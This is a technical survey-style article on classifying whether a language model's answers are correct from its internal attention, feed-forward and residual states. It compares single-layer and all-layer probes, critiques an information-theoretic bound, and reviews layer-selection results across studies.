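# Classifying a language model's answers as right or wrong from the attention, feed-forward and residual states of all its layers

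## What a correctness classifier reads inside a transformer

A correctness classifier estimates whether a large language model's answer to a question is right. It uses the numbers the model computed while producing the answer, without consulting a search engine or another model. Researchers also call this task error detection, confidence estimation or hallucination detection, where a hallucination is a fluent but false answer. Outsiders cannot apply the method to a model that a company offers only through a website or programming interface, because they cannot access the numbers computed inside it.

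A transformer computes attention, feed-forward and residual states in every layer. Most correctness classifiers take their input from a single layer. Some researchers think this discards much of the evidence, so they give the classifier the states from all the layers together. It is hard to test whether this improves on one well-chosen layer, because small choices in how to build and score a classifier can affect the results as much as the number of layers.

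### One token through one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, a small neural network, works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes another vector of the same length and adds it on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for layer l like this:

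h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual state, the running vector for that token after layer l. The attention state a(l) is what the attention block added, and the feed-forward state m(l) is what the feed-forward block added. If vectors had only two numbers, a layer might take (2, 1), add (0.5, −1) from attention and (0, 3) from the feed-forward block, and output (2.5, 3). The attention block takes as input h(l−1) for this token and all earlier ones. The feed-forward block then takes h(l−1) + a(l), so m(l) depends on a(l). Meng and colleagues note that in some GPT variants the two blocks run in parallel instead. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual state into probabilities for the next token.

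The classifier in *InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) takes all three kinds of state from every layer as input. The paper calls h the activation state, while many others call it the hidden state.

Each layer adds to the residual state, so the state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have written so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that information stays in it unless a later layer actively deletes it. The last residual state includes every layer's contribution, but the individual contributions can't be read off the total. Saving h after every layer gives the net change at each layer, a(l) + m(l). Saving a and m separately splits that change into its attention and feed-forward parts.

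The attention state, a(l), is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in an attention block, which run in parallel. Each head has its own attention weights, which determine how much the current token draws on each earlier one. Elhage and colleagues describe how a head computes its output in three steps: it converts each token's residual state into a "value" vector, mixes the value vectors in the proportions given by the weights, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. The attention state therefore contains the information that the heads took from the tokens, while the weights give only the proportions. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5, which is why *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) objects to analyses that use the weights alone.

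Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta that is used throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and each state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. For a single token, a classifier that reads one residual state gets 4,096 inputs. One that reads the residual states of all layers gets 131,072, and one that also reads the attention and feed-forward states gets 393,216.

### Making a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They run the language model on questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" (Hartford), and save its internal states and answers. They compare each answer with the reference and label it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, leaving out refusals. They then train the probe on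 the pairs of states and labels. To judge a new answer, they run the model and feed its saved state to the probe, which outputs a score.

The probe can be as simple as a linear one, which multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds the products and an offset, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. For one layer of Llama-2-7B, this probe has 4,097 parameters. Researchers hold out part of the data for testing, preferably whole questions with all their answers (a question-level split), and often hold out another part, the validation data, for choosing the layer.

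The labels deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. With thousands of answers to grade, researchers normally use a rule or another language model to determine, for example, whether "the city of Hartford, CT" matches "Hartford". In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) label an answer correct if its word overlap with the references, measured by ROUGE-L, averages at least 0.7, or if its score on BLEURT-20, a learned similarity measure, exceeds 0.5 for at least one reference. They label all other answers hallucinations. A correct answer in unusual wording can fail both tests, and a probe trained on such labels learns to predict the results of the grading rule, including its mistakes. The labels also apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model would have answered the same questions differently.

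### Three ways to score it

Suppose a probe scores five answers. The three correct answers get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones get 0.7 and 0.3.

Accuracy at a 0.5 threshold treats every score above 0.5 as a prediction that the answer is correct. Here the probe is wrong only about the answer it scored 0.7, so its accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. Accuracy is easy to understand, but a useless probe can score well on it. If a language model gets 80% of its questions right, a probe that gives every answer 0.9 also has 80% accuracy, even though its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

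AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on the threshold. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The five answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Five pairs are in the right order and one is not (0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 83%. Halving all five scores leaves AUROC at 83% but lowers accuracy to 40%, because no score is then above 0.5.

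Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether the scores mean what they appear to mean as probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure the shortfall, they sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin B by its share of the n predictions:

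ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

With two bins, the lower one contains only the answer at 0.3, which is wrong, so its gap is 0.3. The upper bin contains four answers with an average score of 0.75, three of them correct, so its gap is zero. ECE is one fifth of 0.3, or 6%. With ten bins, the number that Beigi and colleagues use, each answer falls into its own bin and ECE rises to 34%, although the probe is the same. Five answers are far too few for a real evaluation, but ECE does depend on the choice of bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition left the binning ambiguous. A low ECE also doesn't show that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the language model is right 80% of the time, a probe that always outputs 0.8 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%.

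### Which token to read

Every token has its own states, so whoever builds a probe has to pick one token or combine several. Three common choices are the last prompt token, just before the model starts to answer; the last answer token, when the whole answer is available; and the exact answer token, which lies inside the answer. Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer token is the last token of "Hartford".

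They compared the three on several models and datasets, using validation data to choose the best layer for each token. The AUROC values below are for two 2023–24 models on TriviaQA's trivia questions and a set of mathematics problems.

| Token read by the probe | Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | Llama3-8b-instruct, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
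| Last prompt token | 76% | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Last answer token | 71% | 74% | 81% | 82% |
| Exact answer token | 85% | 92% | 83% | 95% |

Classifying from the exact answer token instead of the last answer token improves the score by 2 to 18 points here. This requires finding the exact answer first, which Orgad and colleagues do with another language model call.

A classifier does surprisingly well on the state at the last prompt token, which the model computes before it writes any of its answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this state encodes the model's general ability to answer the question. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that in models above roughly a billion parameters, the probe signal is strongest at this token. The statistical support is modest, since two models pass the usual significance test and a third just misses. The test also compares the last prompt token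 with a later position in the output, not with the exact answer token.

A probe on the last prompt token can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. If the model answers a question ten times, the state at the end of the prompt is identical every time, so all ten answers get the same score even if half are wrong. Sharma and colleagues report within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. Such a probe gets exactly 50% on this measure, however high its ordinary AUROC is.

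Full-depth detectors also differ in which token they read. Beigi and colleagues use the last token of the input, while *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) uses the end-of-sequence token that closes the answer. If two detectors differ in both token and layers, we cannot attribute a difference in their scores to the layers.

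### SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search

Two early methods are the standard baselines. The first is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and ran them through two language models. Their probe, a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, took as input the residual state at the final word of the statement. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not score well just by learning facts about the tested topic, such as cities.

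Azaria and Mitchell did not know which layer to use, so they trained a separate probe on each of five layers per model. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was 71% for the last layer, 73% for layer 28, 76% for layer 24, 81% for layer 20 and 83% for layer 16, the middle of the network. On OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, layer 20 was best at 71%. When they tested the OPT probes on 245 sentences that OPT itself had written, layer 28 was the most accurate, and they could not explain why. They suggested combining several layers as future work.

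The choice of metric also matters. On those 245 sentences, the layer-28 probe had an accuracy of only 64% at the 0.5 threshold but an AUROC of 76%. It ranked the sentences tolerably well but scored too many false ones above 0.5. SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true, while human judges had labeled only 49% of them true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a threshold of about 0.88, which gave 71% accuracy on the rest.

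Later papers run SAPLMA on different layers. Beigi and colleagues use the last layer. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) has three versions, on the final, middle and upper-middle layers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries six layers and reports the best, and *LUMOS* (2026) sweeps the layers and picks the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data. In the original experiments, results from the last and middle layers of Llama-2-7B differed by 12 points, so a new method that beats "SAPLMA" may have beaten a weak version of it.

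The other early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no correctness labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a yes-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They save the model's state for each version and subtract the average state of all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions respectively, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then turns the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

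consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own it would allow answering 0.5 to everything, which the second penalty rules out. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a total penalty of 0.25. The probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair.

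By default, Burns and colleagues read the last token's hidden state in the last layer. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In two models, T5 and UnifiedQA, middle layers worked better than the last one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) takes up a later objection, that the two penalties are not specific to truth. Any feature that flips between the two versions of a question will satisfy them, and the most prominent such feature need not represent whether an answer is true.

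### One layer or all of them

SAPLMA and CCS each read one layer, and both are sensitive to which one. Some researchers have responded to results like these by searching harder for the best layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the best single layer for each model and dataset, with a peak near layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) automates the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen model of similar size, and selects layer 22. Others avoid choosing one layer. Suresh and colleagues expect different layers to matter for different tasks. Sharma and colleagues argue that the useful cues appear in different layers from one response to the next, so any small fixed selection will miss some of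 them, although their own detector reads only layers 15 to 23. Beigi and colleagues favor using all three kinds of state from every layer. Both sides expect probes on many different layers to beat chance, so that result does not settle the disagreement. A detector that reads every layer could gain accuracy that no single-layer probe can reach if the layers carry different parts of the signal, or if the best layer changes from answer to answer. If the layers carry copies of one signal, combining them mostly gives the classifier more inputs to overfit.

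## Information theory and the case for reading every layer

Beigi and colleagues support their all-layer classifier with a theorem. Under two assumptions, a model's internal states contain information about whether its answer is correct, beyond what the question and answer reveal. The algebra is right, but the theorem is vacuous for a frozen model, and even if it weren't, it would give no reason to read 32 layers rather than one. A better argument would be based on how easily a classifier can extract the information rather than how much the states contain.

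### The Δ − ε bound

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. A vertical bar means "given", so I(A; B | X) is the reduction for someone who already knows X.

Let X be the question, Y the model's answer, K the correct answer, Θ the internal states and C the correctness label. Beigi and colleagues assume:

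I(Θ; K | X) − I(Y; K | X) ≥ Δ

H(K | X, Y, C) ≤ ε

They call Δ the internal knowledge advantage. It is how much more the states reveal about the correct answer than the written answer does. The residual uncertainty, ε, is how unsure someone would remain about the correct answer after learning the question, the model's answer and whether that answer is right. The conclusion is:

I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε

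The proof has two steps. The first shows that the states still hold at least Δ bits about K for someone who has already read the answer:

I(Θ; K | X, Y) = I(Θ, X, Y; K) − I(X, Y; K) ≥ I(Θ, X; K) − I(X, Y; K) ≥ Δ

The first inequality holds because dropping Y from the first term can only lower it. Both terms then include the information that X alone gives about K, so it cancels and leaves the difference in the first assumption.

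The second step moves from the correct answer to the correctness label. The chain rule for mutual information splits what Θ reveals about C and K together in two ways, depending on which of them comes first. Setting the two splits equal and dropping a term that cannot be negative gives:

I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ I(K; Θ | X, Y) − I(K; Θ | X, Y, C)

The first step shows that the first term on the right is at least Δ. The second term is at most ε, because the information gained about K cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about K. In other words, the states hold at least Δ bits about the correct answer that the written answer lacks. At most ε of those bits can be about which other answer is correct, so the rest must be about whether the written answer is correct.

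If a question has four equally likely answers and a model is right 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three, its written answer provides 0.64 of the two bits about K. If the states provide 1.5 bits, Δ is 0.86. The answer is wrong 30% of the time, and knowing that it is wrong still leaves three equally likely options, so ε is 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48. The states therefore hold at least 0.38 bits about correctness, out of 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the states provide only one bit about K, the bound is −0.12, which adds nothing because mutual information is never negative.

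The bound gets worse for open-ended questions because ε rises to about 3 bits with 1,000 possible answers instead of four. Suppose the states contain the written answer and a flag showing whether it is wrong. A probe could detect every error, yet Δ is only 0.88 and the bound is about −2.1. So unless the states also come close to identifying the right answer, the theorem does not capture a sign that the model is guessing, which is the signal one would most expect a correctness probe to find. Beigi and colleagues cite evidence that models encode knowledge their answers do not express, but they do not estimate Δ or ε.

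### Why the bound is empty for a frozen model

A frozen model computes its states from text, and Beigi and colleagues read them at the last token of the input, so anyone who has the question and the model can recompute Θ exactly. Θ is therefore fixed given X, so I(Θ; K | X) is zero and Δ cannot be positive. Reading the states at the answer's tokens doesn't help, because they are a function of X and Y together and so, given X, carry no more information about K than Y does. In both cases the left side of the theorem, I(C; Θ | X, Y), is exactly zero, so the theorem is true but shows only that zero is at least some number that is not positive.

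A second argument reaches the same conclusion without referring to the model. The paper's notation K(X) suggests that the correct answer is a function of the question. For example, the capital of Connecticut is always Hartford. If so, H(K | X) is zero. Neither the states nor the written answer can reduce an uncertainty of zero, so Δ cannot be positive.

In a further appendix, Beigi and colleagues explicitly treat the model as fixed and still derive positive values by setting H(C | X, Y) to one bit, reasoning that half the answers in a balanced dataset are right. But one bit is H(C), the uncertainty about correctness before seeing the question or the answer.

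The theorem can be defended if the observer knows neither the capital of Connecticut nor the model's weights. The states can then be informative even to an observer who knows the question, because they depend on weights that training has fitted to facts about the world. This is probably close to what Beigi and colleagues have in mind. But the information then comes from the weights, and anyone who has the weights doesn't need the states.

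The objection is older than correctness probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised it against attempts to measure how much grammar the states of BERT, an earlier language model, contain. They rely on the data processing inequality, which guarantees that no computation on Z can increase its mutual information with anything else:

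I(t(Z); K) ≤ I(Z; K) for any function t

They add the mild assumption that BERT never gives two different inputs the same states, so the states hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that if probing is worth doing, it must be because the states make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

The inequality is a poor guide to choosing layers, because it implies that no layer is a better place to look than the input text. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, so the Shannon information in a full set of token states cannot increase with depth.

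Even if Δ were positive, the theorem would not be a reason to read every layer. The same two-step proof works for any Θ, including the residual state of layer 16 alone, which would have its own Δ. Adding the other layers cannot reduce the information, but the theorem does not show that they add any.

### Usable information

The repair is to ask what a particular kind of classifier can get out of the states. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. For an input Z and the correctness label C, they define:

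H_V(C | Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[Z](C) that any f in V achieves

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C | nothing) − H_V(C | Z)

Here f[Z](C) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true label after seeing Z. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the best a probe can do without any input is to assign each label a probability of 0.5, which gives a log loss of one bit per answer. If the best linear probe on a layer always assigns the true label a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits per answer, so the layer has 0.68 bits of usable information for linear probes. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

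With a restricted family, the data processing inequality no longer holds. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text hold the same Shannon information for someone with unlimited computing power. But ordinary language software can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that a good feature adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

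A layer can likewise make information easier for a probe to use. Suppose an early layer stores two numbers, u and v, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is right exactly when they match. The layer determines correctness completely, but a linear probe on it gets zero bits of usable information. If a later layer stores the product u × v, a linear probe there gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, where a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information. This difference justifies reading internal states instead of the text, and it explains why the choice of layer matters so much for simple probes.

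### What several layers can add to one

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to several inputs. For a layer l and the remaining layers, the gain from reading them all is:

H_V(C | h(l)) − H_V(C | h(l), all other layers)

The gain is provably never negative, as long as the family includes predictors that ignore the extra inputs, for example by giving them zero weight. Its size depends on how the layers divide the signal. Suppose one layer encodes whether the model has identified the person in the question, another encodes whether it has identified the property asked about, and the answer is right only if both are true. If each is true half the time, independently, a linear probe on either layer alone gets 0.31 bits of information about whether the answer is right, and a linear probe on both gets 0.81. If the second layer only repeated the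 first, adding it would provide no gain.

The theory offers little support for full-depth detectors beyond this result, which has two limits. It compares probes of the same family on more or fewer inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe on 32 layers beats a neural network on one. It also concerns log loss (the average negative log probability of the correct label, in bits), which can improve without any change in AUROC.

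Hewitt and colleagues measure how much a second layer adds by training one probe on a baseline layer and another on both layers, then subtracting the scores. They tested this on grammar and sentiment, not correctness. In ELMo, a 2018 model with a word-embedding layer and two layers above it, the top layer alone scored 0.16 bits better than the embedding layer at predicting parts of speech. The two together scored 0.20 bits better, so the embedding layer contributed 0.04 bits that the probe could not get from the top layer. For sentiment, the middle layer alone beat the embedding layer by 0.18 bits, but the two together beat it by only 0.17, although in theory the pair cannot do worse than the middle layer alone.

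In practice it can, because real probes learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues saw this on a larger scale. BERT's states identify the word they belong to, so in principle they hold at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed word vector does. Yet probes on BERT's states did worse than probes on word vectors in six of eleven languages, including Turkish, where the gap was 0.13 bits.

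Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N training examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimated usable information is within

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true value, where B limits the size of the log-probabilities. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and it is the term through which extra layers do their damage. For linear probes with a cap on the size of their weights, the standard bound on R grows with the length of the input vector. Stacking 32 states of equal length makes the input √32, or about 5.7, times as long, and bringing the bound back down takes 32 times as many labeled answers. This is a worst case, and layers that largely repeat each other should cost less. Still, a linear probe on one layer of Llama-2-7B can fit any labeling at all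 of up to 4,097 answers (barring special coincidences among the states), and one on all residual states can do so for 131,073. Many probing datasets have only a few thousand examples, so a full-depth detector needs strong regularization, or an architecture that does not learn a separate weight for every number.

Information theory can also lead researchers to use a band of layers, for quite different reasons. In *FLUE*, Gao, Gong and colleagues estimate a model's uncertainty from random mixtures of residual states from the middle-to-upper layers, chosen because their states are so similar.

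### Layer-wise usable information as a detector

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, turn the idea into a score that needs no training. Their main task is to detect questions that a given passage does not answer. A language model normally applies its output head, the final conversion into next-token probabilities, to the last layer only. Kim and colleagues apply it to every layer and record how improbable the question's own words are, first with the passage in front of the question and then without it. The score is the sum of the differences:

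LI = Σ over layers l of [H_l(question | no passage) − H_l(question | passage)]

A low score is meant to indicate that the passage lacks the information needed to answer the question. The second run covers only the short question, so the whole procedure takes 1.01 to 1.16 times as much computation as a single run. Semantic entropy, which samples many answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, takes about 100 times as much.

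Xu and colleagues define usable information using the best predictor in a family, so it is never negative. Despite its name, Kim and colleagues' score doesn't meet this definition, because it uses one fixed predictor, the output head, which the model learned to apply to the last layer. Their scores can be well below zero, for example −6.8 and −7.7 for two questions about the same children's story. The score also depends only on the passage and the question, so its within-question AUROC is 50%, as for a probe on the last prompt token.

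On three datasets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the score separated the two groups with a higher AUROC than the model's own judgment of its answer, semantic entropy, or versions of the score that used only the first or last layer. The main results are for a model with 3.8 billion parameters. On 100 examples from one dataset, QuAC, the average scores depend heavily on the prompt. With "Is this question answerable?", the averages are 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. The gap grows to 0.184 when the prompt is "Do you like your answer?"

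A smaller result is more directly about correctness. When the prompt asked whether the model was certain, questions it handled correctly averaged 0.47 if answerable and 0.51 if unanswerable, while those it got wrong averaged 0.02 and −0.06. The gap is large, but these are again averages over 100 examples.

To test whether all layers are necessary, Kim and colleagues compare their score with probes on the first and last layers. They use SQuAD, whose questions come with passages, and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. The table gives classification accuracy with and without the instruction "Is this answerable?".

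| Method | SQuAD, no instruction | SQuAD, with instruction | Natural Questions, no instruction | Natural Questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score summed over all layers | 74.8% | 76.4% | 55.9% | 57.3% |
| Probe on the last layer | 51.8% | 59.4% | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| Probe on the first layer | 26.1% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 21.1% |

The advantage over the last layer is large on SQuAD and about one point on Natural Questions. The first-layer results look wrong. If the task has two classes, reversing every prediction of a probe with 17% accuracy gives 83%, far better than anything else in that column. More importantly, the table has no middle layer. Kim and colleagues mention that layer 6 alone strongly separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but they reject it because individual layers are unstable across settings. That may be a good reason to sum the layers, but they do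 not report layer 6's accuracy in this comparison.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, use much less of the model's internal state. They look for a single direction in activation space that makes the model more or less likely to decline to answer, and score each question by how far its state lies along that direction. On two models and four datasets, this method transferred to new datasets better than existing classifiers and prompting methods did. They do not compare it with Kim and colleagues' score, but their result casts doubt on the claim that detecting unanswerable questions requires the full depth of the network.

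### Prediction sets from a layer-wise score

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) adapt the score to judge answers. At each layer, they measure how much the question raises the probability of the words in a sampled answer, then add up the results. Different answers to the same question can therefore get different scores, unlike in Kim and colleagues' version.

The score is then used for conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of a confidence value. The user picks an error rate, say 10%. The method samples answers to calibration questions with known solutions, scores them, and finds a threshold that keeps at least one correct answer for about 90% of the questions. For a new question, it returns every sampled answer that scores above the threshold. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the 10% limit holds on average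 for any score, but a better score gives smaller sets.

Wang and colleagues score each answer half by layer-wise information and half by how often the model gives it. In their hardest test, they calibrate on one academic subject in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and test on another, so the guarantee no longer applies. Averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of answer sets without a correct answer fell from 14.4% with SConU-Pro, an earlier method that uses only the model's outputs, to 11.9%. The average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The gains were much smaller when calibration and test questions both came from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of sets without a correct answer fell from 23.2% to 22.6%, and the average set shrank from 1.70 answers to 1.63.

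Changing how the model is run can upset the calibration, as a change of subject can. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds, across eight small models and four datasets, that changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights after calibration makes conformal methods considerably less reliable than standard tests suggest.

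Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that internal scores can improve on output-based ones, particularly on unfamiliar subjects. They are weaker evidence that reading every layer helps, because the new score also differs from the others in comparing each answer's probability with and without the question. That comparison could be made at the last layer alone, but Wang and colleagues do not test that version.

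## Where probes trained on one layer at a time find the signal

Researchers usually locate a correctness signal by training a separate probe on every layer and comparing the scores. In most models the scores rise through the early layers, level off around the middle or later, and often dip at the end. The best layer varies widely between studies, but much of that variation looks like noise, because neighboring layers often score almost equally well.

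### How the best depth varies between models

*Detection Without Correction* reports the widest range. It uses linear probes on the residual state at the last prompt token in seven models, each answering 500 TriviaQA questions. Depth here means a layer's position as a share of the total, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
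| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 62% | 9% |
| Pythia-160M | 10% | 48% | 45% |
| Pythia-410M | 21% | 63% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33% | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-2 XL | 29% | 66% | 59% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 44% | 60% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 63% | 85% |

The results for the small models are weak evidence. GPT-2 Small got 66 questions right, so an AUROC near 62% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the probe on Pythia-160M does no better than guessing. With scores this low, which layer scores highest is largely a matter of chance. The 0% for Pythia-410M refers to the embedding layer, where the state depends only on the token itself. If all prompts end in the same token, a probe there cannot distinguish between questions. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, got exactly 50% from that layer in all their models. *Detection Without Correction* acknowledges that its result may be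 an extraction error.

Even the better probes in the table are weak. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better guide in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Pythia-6.9B it reached 76%, against 66% for the best probe at any of five token positions. (The abstract puts this gap at 15.7 points, the results table at 10.1.)

Results are more consistent with more data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses 100,000 labels for a truth task on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every size, the best layer is between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Probing that layer instead of the last one lowers the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest, so a last-layer baseline is closer to the best single-layer probe in large models.

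In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on each layer in turn, using search-style questions from WebQuestions. Scores peaked around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 88%, and around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. In Gemma-3-4B they peaked near layer 28, but fluctuated a lot between layers. The three estimates of the best depth for Qwen2.5-7B are now 68%, 71% and 85% of the way through the layers.

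Bhatnagar and colleagues think the scores fall in the last layers because the model is preparing to predict the next token and discards information about its confidence that is no longer needed. This is plausible, but the curves don't show whether it is true. The scores would also fall if the information stayed but became harder for a probe to read, for instance because later layers added much larger vectors to it.

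Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in setup. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the signal peaks at the final layer in the GPT-2 family and at 46–75% of depth in larger models, whereas in the table above it peaks at 9% in GPT-2 Small. That paper supplies answers for the models to read, while the probes in the table use a state from before any answer exists.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the median best layer for states read just before the answer is at 68%, 69% and 83% of depth in three sizes of Qwen3. Its distance from the end of the model varies less, at 9, 11 and 11 layers. That distance varies more across datasets, with a median of 15 layers for TriviaQA and 9 for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

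### How much the choice of layer costs

An unstable best layer matters little if most other layers do almost as well, as they do in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). On PopQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC stays within 1 point of its maximum from three eighths of the depth upward in a Llama and a Qwen model, and within 3 points in a Gemma model. The study uses the layer at about 44% of depth in every model. Across three models and three concepts, that layer scores at most 0.6 points below the best one.

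Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, shows that the layer selected from such a plateau varies with how the data are split. Di Cicco used the residual state at the last prompt token to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would solve a programming problem at the first attempt. Only layers 29 to 36 of 36 were saved, and their cross-validated AUROC values all lay between 87.3% and 87.8%. Di Cicco then split the 444 problems into training and test sets in 50 random ways, each time choosing a layer using only the training problems. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 13 times, layer 33 8 times, and every other layer at least twice.

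Only the random split changed between these runs. A change in the best layer from one experiment to the next is therefore weak evidence that the layers contain different information, although researchers sometimes cite it as a reason to read them all. The two layers that most often performed best were also the earliest ones saved, so the true peak may be in an even earlier layer.

The whole procedure, including the choice of layer, reached an AUROC of 88.1% on test problems, compared with 65.7% for prompt length alone. To test how much the probe relied on length, Di Cicco fitted a line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the state from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the probe. AUROC fell only to 84.2%, which rules out a simple length effect, but other properties of the problem could still matter. For example, Di Cicco capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, so the probe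 may partly be predicting whether the solution will fit within that limit.

Goel and colleagues asked whether a probe that detects an error in the prompt also predicts a wrong answer. They gave their models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and silently replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC of at least 98%, and the best layer for probing the last token was between 39% and 64% of the way through the model. The peak is again loosely defined, since one table in the paper gives layer 22 for Qwen2.5-3B and another gives layer 26, with scores 0.1 points apart.

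The same probes could not predict failure. Among corrupted problems, they scored 47–53% at identifying the ones the model got wrong despite solving the clean version. Detecting an error is evidently different from being misled by it. But Goel and colleagues trained these probes to detect corruption and did not retrain them on failures, so the states may well contain information about failure that these probes did not pick up. Such failures were also scarce, because the standard models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems.

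### Exact answer tokens, attention heads and neurons

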